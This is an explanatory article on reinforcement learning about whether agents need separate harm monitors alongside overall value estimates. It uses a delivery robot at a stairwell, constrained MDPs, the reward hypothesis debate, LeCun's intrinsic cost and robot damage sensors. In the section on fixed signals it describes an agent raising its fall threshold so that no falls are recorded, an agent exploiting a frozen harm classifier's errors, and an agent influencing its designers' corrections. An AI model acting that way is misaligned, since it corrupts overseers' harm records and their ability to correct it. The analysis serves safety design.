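# Separate fast harm monitors and overall evaluators in learning agents

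## What harm monitors and overall evaluators are

A harm monitor is a part of a learning agent that outputs only how near or how likely harm is. An overall evaluator estimates how well things will go in the long run, combining gains and losses in one number. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial from numerical rewards, a standard agent has only the evaluator. A crash or a burnt-out motor counts as a negative reward, which the agent adds to its other rewards. Animals seem to work differently, since pain and fear can act before the animal weighs up the whole situation. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have all asked whether an artificial agent should also have a separate danger signal, though they have not always meant the same thing by it.

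### The parts of a learning agent

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the usual formal description. At each step the agent is in a state, s, which describes what matters about its present situation (for a robot, perhaps its position and battery charge). It takes an action, a. It then moves to a new state, s′, which depends partly on chance, and receives a reward, r, a single number that can be positive or negative. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

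The aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, not just at the next step. Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight when γ = 0.9 and about 0.1 per cent when γ = 0.5. A γ of exactly 1 means no discounting, which works for tasks that end.

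A value function predicts this discounted total. The most important version here is Q(s, a), the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Because value includes future rewards, a state that gives no immediate reward can still have a high value if it leads to rewards later. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest Q.

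### A robot at a stairwell

Suppose a delivery robot carrying a parcel is at a fork in a corridor. The short route passes the top of an open stairwell, where the robot has a 2 per cent chance of falling. It earns 10 points if it arrives by that route. The long route has no risk, and the robot earns 8 points for taking it.

If a fall ends the run with no points and γ is 1, the short route is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 points on average and the long route 8. A robot that maximises points therefore always takes the short route. Over a thousand deliveries, it collects about 9,800 points instead of 8,000 and falls down the stairs about twenty times. Whether the short route is better overall depends on how large the penalty for a fall should be, given the repairs, the damage to the parcel and any injuries to people below. The example deliberately leaves that penalty unspecified.

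The robot does not start out with these values and has to learn them. In Q-learning, a method that Watkins published in 1989, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The "max" picks out the best action a′ available in the new state. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes.

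Early in training, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the robot's estimate for "short route" at the fork is 6. It takes that route and reaches the landing beside the stairwell, which earns no points. The best action on the landing has an estimate of 9, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1, and the estimate at the fork rises to 6 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 6.21. It rose only because the next estimate was high. In this way, a distant outcome gradually affects the estimates for earlier steps, moving back one step per visit.

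Now the robot falls, which ends the run. It will earn no more points, so the error on the landing is 0 − 9 = −9, which lowers that estimate from 9 to 8.1. A locked door that ended the run without points would have produced the same error. A designer can penalize a fall more heavily by subtracting, say, 50 points, but a 50-point penalty for losing the parcel would have the same effect on the estimate. The estimate reflects how much the robot lost, but not what kind of loss it was.

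### What separates a monitor from an evaluator

| | Harm monitor | Overall evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Signs of danger, and often a cost signal: a record of harm kept apart from the reward, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise | The state, and rewards of every kind |
| Predicts | Whether harm will come, or how soon | Total discounted reward |
| Outputs | A probability, a distance or an alarm | A value in points for each state or action |
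| At the fork | 0.02 for the short route, 0 for the long | 9.8 for the short route, 8 for the long |

Changing the benefits while keeping the dangers fixed shows the difference between a harm monitor and an overall evaluator. If the reward for the short route doubles to 20 points, the evaluator's figure for it rises from 9.8 to 19.6. The monitor's figure stays at 0.02 because the stairwell is no more dangerous than before.

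The definition distinguishes monitors from evaluators by their outputs, not their hardware. One neural network can produce both outputs from the same sensors, and a monitor can learn by much the same update rule as the evaluator, with the cost signal in place of the reward. The definition also doesn't specify what the agent does with the monitor's output. The agent might stop, slow down, or pass the output to a planner that maximises reward while keeping expected harm below a limit (a constrained decision problem). Aapo Hyvärinen's book chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts* makes a similar distinction for fear, treating the detection of a threat and the interruption of everything else as separate computations. Further evaluation may show that a threat is not urgent enough to interrupt anything.

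A harm monitor is also useless as an agent's only guide to action, because a robot that just minimised its chance of falling would never leave the depot.

### What "fast" and "local" can mean

People who argue for a separate danger signal usually want it to be fast. The word covers at least three properties.

A signal can be quick to compute, with little time between the sensor reading and the output. It can have a short horizon, covering only harm in the next few steps. Or it can be quick to learn, needing one or two bad experiences instead of thousands. The robot literature has mixed these up, using "fear" for two mechanisms that have almost nothing in common. Moerland and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2012) made fear act on the learning rate α, while von Haugwitz and colleagues (2012) linked it to 1 − γ, which on a plain reading shortens the agent's horizon as fear rises.

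A signal can be local in two senses. It can be local in time, rising and falling with what is happening now, or it can belong to a particular thing, such as a state, an action or a part of the body. Five devices that a delivery robot might carry show how freely these properties combine.

| Device | Quick to compute? | Short horizon? | Quick to learn? | Momentary? | About a particular place, action or part? |
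|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in the left bumper that triggers the brakes | Yes | Yes | Built in | Yes | Yes |
| Trained network that gives the chance of any fall before the shift ends | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Danger mark on the map after a single fall | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simulation of the next second of motion that takes five seconds to run | No | Yes | Built in | Yes | Yes |
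| Relay from the building's fire alarm | Yes | Yes | Built in | Yes | No |

Only the bumper switch fully fits the phrase "fast, local danger signal", and it involves no learning. The simulation produces its result four seconds too late to help. The map mark lasts for weeks and is most useful when the robot plans the next day's round, so it is unlike a sudden alarm, even though a single fall was enough to create it.

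Each kind of speed has a drawback. A monitor that looks only one step ahead outputs 0 at the fork, where the robot chooses its route, and doesn't output 0.02 until the robot is on the landing. A monitor that learns very quickly gets the size of the risk wrong. With α = 0.1, a single fall raises its estimate from 0 to 0.1, five times the true figure. With α = 1, the estimate jumps to 1 and drops back to 0 the next time the robot gets past safely. Some harms can't be learned from experience at all. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* points out that an agent that discovers by trial that a situation is lethal has discovered it too late.

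An overall evaluator can also be fast, so speed alone does not make something a harm monitor. The same chapter treats valence, the immediate sense that a thing is good or bad, as a neural network's quick approximation of state value. Valence is fast in the first sense, but it assesses the state overall, so it counts as a fast evaluator.

### Where the idea came from

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the idea its first clear computational form in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer programs, unlike people, had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time. Simon started from a basically serial mind that works through a hierarchy of goals and puts new ones in a queue. This is good enough in a mild environment, but in the real world some goals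 have deadlines. For example, someone in the path of a falling rock has to move before finishing earlier goals.

Simon concluded that such a mind needs an interrupt system. Some process must run more or less continuously beside the main task to notice when something urgent comes up (a single processor can manage this by switching rapidly between the two). That process must also be able to make the mind drop its current task, whether or not the mind resumes it later. He argued that much of what people call emotion is this system at work. He also allowed for learning, through which new stimuli gain the power to interrupt, old ones lose it, and the responses improve with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced one rarely does. But an intense, persistent stimulus can repeatedly interrupt the response to itself, which keeps the person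 from doing anything useful.

Simon's interrupts respond to sudden events in the environment, bodily needs such as hunger, and associations in memory that arouse anxiety, so they are not limited to harm.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, developed the idea over several decades. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) described how fulfilling or violating one motive can disturb processes started by other motives. *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) described a design with one or more global "alarm" systems alongside three other kinds of mechanism: reactive ones, deliberative ones that reason about hypothetical situations, and a "meta-management" layer that monitors the agent's own thinking.

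Sloman's *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001) describes the alarm in the most detail. It takes inputs from all over the system, matches them against patterns, and can redirect the whole system at once. It is quick to compute, but because it only matches patterns it is typically "stupid" and makes mistakes, though training can improve it. Like Simon's interrupts, it is broader than a harm monitor, since in Sloman's examples it can set off pouncing on prey as well as freezing and fleeing. Sloman also proposed a filter with an adjustable threshold to protect slow deliberation from constant interruption during intricate work, though a strong enough alarm can still get through.

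Sloman held that if the more intelligent parts of the system could run faster, and on more complete information, no stupider mechanism would need to override them. The case for the alarm therefore rests on limited resources. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, also complained that readers had taken the 1981 paper to show that intelligence requires emotions. He and Monica Croucher had claimed only that the mechanisms an agent needs in a fast-changing world make emotional states possible as a side effect, which does not make the emotions themselves necessary.

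Moerland and colleagues found 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning, and fear is among the emotions that researchers implemented most often. Few of these versions of fear would stay the same if the benefits changed and the dangers did not. Gadanho and Hallam (1998, 2001) derived a robot's fear from its collisions, as a harm monitor would, but they made the fear less sensitive when the robot was hungry or restless. Salichs and Malfaz (2012) defined the fear of a state as the worst Q-value the agent had ever recorded there. Q-values come from the overall evaluator, so a state where the robot once missed a large reward can become frightening even if nothing harmful happened there. Matsuda and colleagues (2011) came closest to a harm monitor, with a separate value function for fear that the agent updates when it receives a penalty. It is hard to judge how much any of these designs achieved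 because, as Moerland and colleagues note, many of the papers did not specify how the emotion depended on its inputs, which also makes them hard to replicate.

### The questions to settle

Sloman's condition suggests that a separate danger signal might not be needed. A robot that can work out the full value of each action in time, using the right penalty for a fall, has no obvious need for a harm monitor. It is unclear how often real agents are in that position, and whether a single right penalty exists.

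A monitor might still help where it is not strictly needed, by making an agent safer for the same reward or easier to train and check. Some engineers already favor this approach. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "safety as architecture, not as a penalty term" among the field's future directions. A fair test would compare an agent that has a monitor with one whose single evaluator has been set well, since almost any agent looks good next to one that ignores harm.

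*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) identifies a trade-off between safety and efficiency when learned reflexes to withdraw from danger conflict with choices based on the consequences of actions. In the stairwell example, a robot that always avoids the stairs loses 1.8 points on every trip if a fall does no harm beyond the lost delivery. The loss shrinks as the true harm of a fall increases.

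## Whether one number can handle both harm and benefit

The stairwell example did not specify how many points, C, the robot should lose for a fall. The short route earns 9.8 − 0.02C points on average and the long route still earns 8, so the robot takes the short route when C is below 90 and the long route when C is above 90. C is an exchange rate, the amount of reward that counts as equal to one fall. If a designer sets C at 100, the short route earns 7.8 points on average and the robot takes the long route. An overall evaluator with a suitable penalty can therefore keep the robot off the stairs without any harm monitor.

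### Prices and limits

Combining harm and benefit into one number works until the benefits change. Suppose the reward for arriving by the short route rises from 10 points to 20. One robot loses 100 points if it falls. Another has no such penalty but must not pick a route with more than a 1 per cent chance of a fall.

| | Prize of 10 | Prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, before any charge for falls | 9.8 | 19.6 |
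| Short route, with a charge of 100 | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| Long route | 8 | 8 |
| Charge at which the routes tie | 90 | 580 |
| Robot with a charge of 100 takes | Long route | Short route |
| Robot with a 1 per cent limit takes | Long route | Long route |

The robot with the penalty goes back to the stairs. Each extra point of reward raises the penalty needed to keep it away by 49 points.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the 100-point penalty represents. If the repairs, the parcel and the injuries are worth 100 points, the robot is right to go, and the robot with the limit gives up 9.6 points on every trip. But the designer may have picked 100 only because it kept the robot off the stairs. In that case, the penalty no longer does what the designer intended, because the new prize outweighs it.

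Setting a penalty also requires different knowledge from setting a limit. Someone who knows how bad a fall is can set a penalty of 100 without knowing how dangerous the stairs are, and leave the robot to work out the rest. Knowing only that the building's insurer tolerates one fall in a hundred trips is enough to set a limit, but finding a penalty with the same effect would also require knowing how dangerous the stairs are and how much the prizes are worth.

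### When a penalty can replace a limit

Engineers write a rule like the insurer's as a constrained decision problem. Let V_r(π) be the total reward the agent can expect under policy π, V_c(π) the total cost signal it can expect, and d the limit. The task is to

maximise V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

The limit applies to the average over everything the policy might do, so a robot that picks its route at random can sometimes take the stairs and still stay within the limit. The one-route rule in the table did not allow this.

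The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit back into a price. The Lagrangian adds the two parts together, using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ [V_c(π) − d]

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is an ordinary learning problem in which each unit of harm subtracts λ points from the reward. λ is therefore the exchange rate again. The highest value of L at any given λ is also an upper bound on the reward the agent can get within the limit, because L subtracts nothing from the reward of a policy that keeps to the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest upper bound. If that bound is still above the best reward attainable within the limit, the difference is the duality gap.

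In the stairwell, with a prize of 10 and a limit of 1 per cent, suppose the robot takes the short route with probability q. It earns 8 + 1.8q points on average and falls with probability 0.02q. The limit caps q at one half, so the robot can earn at most 8.9 points. In the dual problem, when λ is below 90, the short route is best and the ceiling is 9.8 − 0.01λ. When λ is above 90, the long route is best and the ceiling is 8 + 0.01λ. The lowest ceiling is 8.9, at λ = 90. This equals the most the robot can earn within the limit, so there is no duality gap.

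*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds far more generally. It assumes that rewards are bounded, that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and that the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities. The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a duality gap.

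Their proof uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, counting later visits less. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy with those frequencies, and its reward and cost are the same weighted average of the two policies' rewards and costs. A graph of the best attainable reward against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. In the stairwell, the graph rises as 8 + 90d until the limit d reaches 2 per cent, then stays flat at 9.8. The slope of the rising part, 90 points per fall, is the exchange rate. A robot that had to commit to one route could earn only 8 points under the 1 per cent limit, while the lowest ceiling would still be 8.9, leaving a gap of 0.9.

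This strongly supports the view that a well-chosen penalty is enough. The right penalty gives the same best score as a separate limit. Paternain and colleagues add that penalties and limits produce the same Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where an agent can get more reward only by causing more harm. They still use limits because a limit is often much simpler to specify, and because tuning penalties by hand can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

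One test of the idea used a grid where the agent has to cross one of two bridges. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each step elsewhere subtracts 1. The shortest path uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. The agent learned to take the safe bridge. The gap effectively vanished when the program found the exact best path for each penalty, and shrank more slowly when it improved the policy by small steps. With a very coarse representation of the grid, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

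The theorem also has limits. A neural network can represent only some policies, and the bound on the resulting error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This term is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The proof uses the same discount factor for reward and harm, so it doesn't directly cover a danger signal with a shorter horizon than the evaluator's. Uncertainty about the world can also bring the gap back. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is above zero when the designer knows only upper and lower bounds on a transition probability, and disappears when those bounds coincide.

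### The mixture that no penalty picks out

A summed reward can match the best score possible under a harm limit without singling out the plan that achieves it. With a 1 per cent limit, the best plan takes the short route half the time. At an exchange rate of 90, the short route scores 9.8 − 1.8 = 8 and the long route also scores 8, so every mixture of the two scores 8. A robot that maximises the summed reward may therefore take the short route half the time, always or never. At a rate of 89 it always takes the short route and at 91 it never does, so no rate makes the half-and-half plan the only best one.

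In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári (2020) calls the argument that the best multiplier merges several rewards into one "seriously flawed". An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but in some constrained problems every policy without randomness is worse than a random mixture.

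His example has two states, left and right, and counts only the next step. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of the main reward and loses 1 point of a second reward. An agent on the right earns 1 point of each. The second reward must average at least zero. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, always moving breaks this limit, and never moving earns an average of 0.25 points of the main reward. Moving from the left one time in three earns 0.5 and just meets the limit. The best proportion depends on how often the agent starts on the left, whereas an ordinary problem has a policy that is best from every starting point.

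Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a task where an agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much of the rest as possible at a base. If the weights on the sites are low, the agent stays at the base as much as it can. If one site has a high weight, the agent never leaves it. If all three places have equal weight, every plan scores the same. The same four researchers had written the duality paper, and they accept both that the best policy always maximises the Lagrangian and that many bad ones do too.

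Their remedy is to treat the multiplier as part of the agent's state and keep adjusting it while the agent works. Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0, and after each block of trips adds 400 times the amount by which its fall rate exceeded 1 per cent. On the short route the rate is 2 per cent (ignoring luck), so λ rises by 4 per block until it reaches 92. The robot then switches to the long route, where λ drops to 88, and switches back. From then on it alternates, making half its trips on each route. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that this kind of switching meets the limits in the long run and comes close to the best reward, even though the agent never settles on the best policy.

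The multiplier keeps a running record of how far the agent has exceeded its budget. To update it, the robot has to count falls separately from points. This count covers past falls but doesn't predict future ones, so it is not yet a harm monitor.

A single reward can produce the same alternation if it changes over time, for example with a penalty of 80 for a fall on odd-numbered trips and 100 on even-numbered ones. But a fall is no worse on even-numbered trips, and the designer could find those figures only after working out the answer by other means. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) showed that rewards that depend only on the state and action, and stay fixed over time, cannot capture every goal in a broad class that includes constrained problems.

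A designer might also refuse to let the robot randomise. Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to justify to customers and make a system's decisions harder to explain. Suppose the building also has a ramp, with a 1 per cent chance of a fall and average earnings of 8.5 points before any penalty. If the robot has to use one route, the ramp is now the best choice within the limit. But no penalty makes the robot choose it, because the ramp beats the long route only if the penalty for a fall is below 50 points, and beats the short route only if it is above 130. A robot that can mix routes does not need the ramp, since splitting its trips between the other two earns 8.9 points at the same risk.

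### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number, the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a related claim about intelligence. It argues that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and rejects the view that each ability needs to be treated as a separate problem with its own signals or objectives.

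"Reward is enough" describes an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To do well in a rich enough world, the agent might have to learn to classify pebbles, predict tides and persuade people to help. By the same reasoning, a robot that gets points only for deliveries might develop its own way of detecting dangerous stairs, if falls made it miss enough deliveries. The paper's hypothesis is therefore compatible with harm monitors inside agents. It implies only that the designer does not have to add harm as a second objective.

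Some critics objected to the whole project. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim so vague that it was almost meaningless. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) traced it to the economist's model of a purely self-interested person and to radical behaviourism. These objections concern intelligence in general and have little bearing on how an agent should treat harm.

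In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accepted that agents maximise reward but denied that one number can represent it. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs, as with the ramp, and that some priorities cannot be expressed as a number at all, such as a strict ranking in which the agent compares points only between equally safe options. A fixed penalty cannot enforce that ranking if prizes have no upper limit, because a large enough prize will outweigh it. A large penalty does work when prizes have a known limit and the list of routes is short. For prizes of up to 20 points in the stairwell, any penalty over 580 is enough.

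Vamplew and colleagues also argued that one reward signal could not combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This doesn't follow, since an accurate evaluator will already give a low value to waiting if a wound gets worse by the minute. They themselves describe evolution as a process with a single objective, reproductive fitness, that produced animals with many drives.

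A simpler explanation for separate systems in animals may be that they save energy, as an essay on the website Reducing Suffering speculates. If a single set of neurons signals good events by firing faster and bad ones by firing slower, it has to fire a good deal even when nothing is happening so that it has room to slow down. Two sets, one for each kind of event, can both stay quiet most of the time.

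The argument from human oversight is more persuasive. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the engineers who build a self-driving car are rarely the people who should decide how to weigh travel time against injuries. If the car predicts these separately, other people can inspect the trade-off and change it. The researchers also imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate estimates could detect that the right trade-off is unknown, and ask a person or shut down. After an accident, it could also report which trade-off it had made. These uses require separate predictions, though the system could still add them up with fixed weights to choose an action.

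### What a single reward requires of a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) tried to establish exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treated a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. A history is everything the agent observes and does. They proved that a single reward can represent the goal if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The reward depends only on the latest step, and the discount factor may differ from step to step.

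- Completeness: for any two gambles, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the same chance of a third outcome C is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
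- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which guarantee a numerical measure of how good each history is. The fifth makes it possible to build that measure from rewards for single steps.

Bowling and colleagues showed with a small example that a constrained goal can violate both independence and continuity, and the stairwell example shows the same. Under a 1 per cent limit, always taking the long route is better than always taking the short route, which breaks the limit. If each is mixed equally with the long route, the first is still the long route, worth 8 points, but the second becomes the half-and-half plan, which keeps to the limit and earns 8.9. The preference has reversed, so independence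 fails. Continuity fails because no gamble between the half-and-half plan and the short route is exactly as good as the long route. Giving the short route any chance in that gamble breaks the limit, and giving it none leaves the half-and-half plan, which is better than the long route.

One could take this as a refutation of the reward hypothesis, since limits on risk are an ordinary thing to want, or as a sign that something is wrong with the limit. A robot on the half-and-half plan tosses a coin at the fork and gets the stairs. It now has a 2 per cent chance of a fall. If it applied the same limit again, it would have to turn back, although the plan was acceptable a moment earlier. A robot with a fixed penalty for falls never has this problem. A limit therefore looks more like a rule for managing many trips than a full account of how bad a fall is, though an insurer or a regulator may want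 such a rule.

Bowling and colleagues did not declare the hypothesis true or false. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a more critical conclusion from their theorem. If the hypothesis is right, rewards can express only goals whose parts are always comparable and share a common measure. The paper recommends openness to other ways of describing an agent's goals. In the stairwell example, this matters to anyone who thinks that no number of deliveries equals an injury to a passer-by, since that person would reject any exchange rate between the two, whether 90, 100 or another number.

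Sometimes a single reward is enough once the agent has memory. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1, with a heavy penalty for variation in the total. The best choice is the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. No reward based only on the latest step can produce this behavior, but a reward can if the state includes the first result.

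### Expressing a goal, learning it and keeping it

People who want to separate harm from reward may be claiming that one number can't express the goal, that an agent can't learn the goal safely from one number, or that an agent can't keep the goal when its tasks change.

The arguments about constraints are mostly about what a single number can express, and they succeed for one kind of goal. A designer who wants a fixed limit on average harm can't always express it as a fixed penalty. A designer who has already decided how much benefit would justify a fall loses nothing by using one number. Even the designer with a limit needs only a record of harm and a way to enforce the limit. Both can be slow and cover long periods, so these arguments don't show that an agent needs a quick, local alarm.

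These results have little bearing on safe learning. The duality theorem compares the best available policies, regardless of what happens while the agent is finding them. The robot with the adjustable multiplier used the stairs for its first 23 blocks of 100 trips. That meant about 46 falls when the limit allowed 23, yet the long-run guarantee still holds. Starting with a high multiplier would prevent this, but so would starting a single evaluator with a pessimistic estimate of the stairs. A separate harm estimate that learns only from falls also has to wait for the first fall, which takes 50 trips on average at a 2 per cent risk per trip.

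Storing harm and benefit separately plausibly helps a robot adapt when its task changes, but it isn't always enough. A robot that stores 9.8 points and a 0.02 chance of a fall can respond at once when the designer lowers the penalty for a fall from 100 to 50, because 9.8 − 1 = 8.8 now beats the alternative's 8. A robot that stored only the total, 7.8, can't tell how much of it was due to falls. Vamplew and colleagues list this adaptability as one of the main advantages of separate rewards. However, the stored figures are only right for the policy that produced them. If the new penalty would change what the robot does further along the route, the robot needs new predictions or a set of policies learned in advance for different penalties.

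A new task sometimes calls for a different limit on harm. A hospital robot carrying blood for an emergency should perhaps accept a risk that would be reckless when carrying a parcel. A robot that subtracts a penalty for harm from the task's benefit makes this adjustment automatically. An agent may also forget a danger during later training, and neither a penalty nor a limit solves that learning problem by itself. If the only worry is that an agent gives too little weight to harm, a stronger response to punishment might serve the same purpose as a separate system, as Mahajan and colleagues concede.

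## Where the first signal of harm comes from

Before the delivery robot's monitor can learn from a record of falls, something has to mark each fall in that record with a 1. A tilt switch or a person watching camera footage could do this, but their records would differ if a child gently tipped the robot onto a carpet. The monitor learns to predict the record and has no other information about harm, so any mistake in the record becomes a mistake in its predictions.

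### Signals fixed by the designer

The simplest solution is to build the signal in. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, designed an agent around a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that measures the agent's discomfort at each moment. In a robot, this cost would rise when forces overload its body, when it encounters dangerous heat, chemicals or voltages, and when its battery is low. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary for general readers, adds violations of hard-coded limits on behavior to this list.

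Next to the intrinsic cost sits a trainable critic, which forecasts the intrinsic cost to come. The agent tries to keep the sum of the two low:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

Here s is the state, IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC is the critic's forecast. Each ICᵢ measures one thing, such as heat, and uᵢ is its weight. A memory stores each state with the time and the intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the system retrieves an old state and the intrinsic cost recorded some steps later, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its forecast and that cost. LeCun suggests that pain in animals may come from something like the intrinsic cost and fear from something like the critic, in which case fear would be learned from past pain.

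Individual terms of the intrinsic cost can be harm monitors. The heat term, for instance, stays the same when the robot's prospects improve. The intrinsic cost as a whole is not a harm monitor, because it adds pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure into one number.

LeCun holds that neither learning nor outside modification should ever change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". For example, suppose the delivery robot records a fall whenever it tilts by more than 45 degrees, and training can adjust that angle to reduce the recorded cost. Raising the angle to 180 degrees is much easier than finding a safer route, and it brings the cost to zero without preventing any falls. The critic would then correctly predict that no falls will be recorded.

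Even if the terms of the intrinsic cost are fixed, their weights and inputs can change. In LeCun's design, a module called the configurator sets the weights to suit the task. If it set the weight on heat close to zero for a job beside a furnace, the heat term would still measure correctly but have almost no effect. The intrinsic cost also gets its input from a perception system that learns. If training changes how that system represents a hot surface, the same formula can produce a different cost for that surface.

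Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes the brain in similar terms in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He argues that an innate reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that every human desire comes from it directly or indirectly. The cortex and several other regions learn from scratch. LeCun's agent adds its costs into one total, but Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, each forecasting a different signal from the innate circuits. One might forecast a sweet taste and another crying. Only one forecasts valence, the overall judgement of whether a thought is good or bad. The innate circuits receive all these forecasts and direct information about pain, hunger or the sight of a snake, and they can overrule the valence forecast.

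The separate forecasts matter when the body's needs change. An animal that has learned to dislike a very salty taste may need salt later. Its learned valence for the taste is still negative, but a separate forecast that salt is coming lets the innate circuits override it. An animal that had learned only the overall value would have to taste the salt again to learn that it was now good. A separate forecast of injury could likewise let innate circuits respond to the injury even when the overall valence is high.

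Byrnes presents much of this as his own view, not a consensus among neuroscientists, and expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. But he is not the only one to propose many innate teaching signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes its writer's 2016 suggestion that evolution had built many specific cost functions into the brain to train different parts of the cortex.

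### What designers leave out

A fixed signal covers only the harms that its designers foresaw. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) describes two built-in reflex systems that protect a humanoid robot when it falls. Shimizu and colleagues optimised theirs for falls that start from a still, upright pose. Ruiz-del-Solar and colleagues built one that copes with a fall from any position, but they optimised it for robot football, so it suits only even surfaces.

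A sensor can also measure harm to the wrong party. A term for overloaded joints registers damage to the robot, but a robot with thick padding could knock someone down the stairs without overloading its joints. LeCun suggests adding terms that make human pain unpleasant to the agent, but doesn't specify how to compute them. Byrnes considers this an open problem and examines one possible solution in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In this solution, people would label videos by how well the humans in them are doing, and engineers would train a classifier on the labels, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

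He objects that an agent searching for low-cost situations will also find ones that the classifier misjudges. For example, it might discover that watching films of happy people lowers its cost, then edit the films until strange textures lower the cost further than any real person could. Freezing the classifier prevents drift, but it also preserves its errors while the agent gets better at finding them.

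LeCun's ban on outside modification therefore seems too strict. Designers could prevent the agent's training from altering the signal while keeping the ability to correct it themselves. One risk is that a capable agent might try to influence the corrections.

### Damage sensors and unexpected sensations

Roboticists usually build in a signal of actual or potential physical damage, which is narrower than a full intrinsic cost. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues call this signal nociception and distinguish it from pain, which is an experience. Animals have specialised receptors for it. In robots, the signal has mostly triggered preprogrammed reflexes. After a collision, a robot built by Matsunaga and colleagues moved away and avoided that spot until a simulated pain signal faded. Kuehn and Haddadin sorted the force on a touch sensor into four levels, from none to severe, and made the robot's withdrawal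 depend on the level.

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether nociception could also help a robot learn. They simulated the arm of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint, and trained it to bring its hand within 10 millimetres of a target. The damage signal came on when a joint entered the last 10 per cent of its range at either end, and was strongest at the limit. The shoulder turns through 94 degrees, so its signal came on in the last 9.4 degrees on each side. The researchers gave some arms the signal as an extra input, subtracted it from the reward for others, did both for a third group, and did neither for a fourth.

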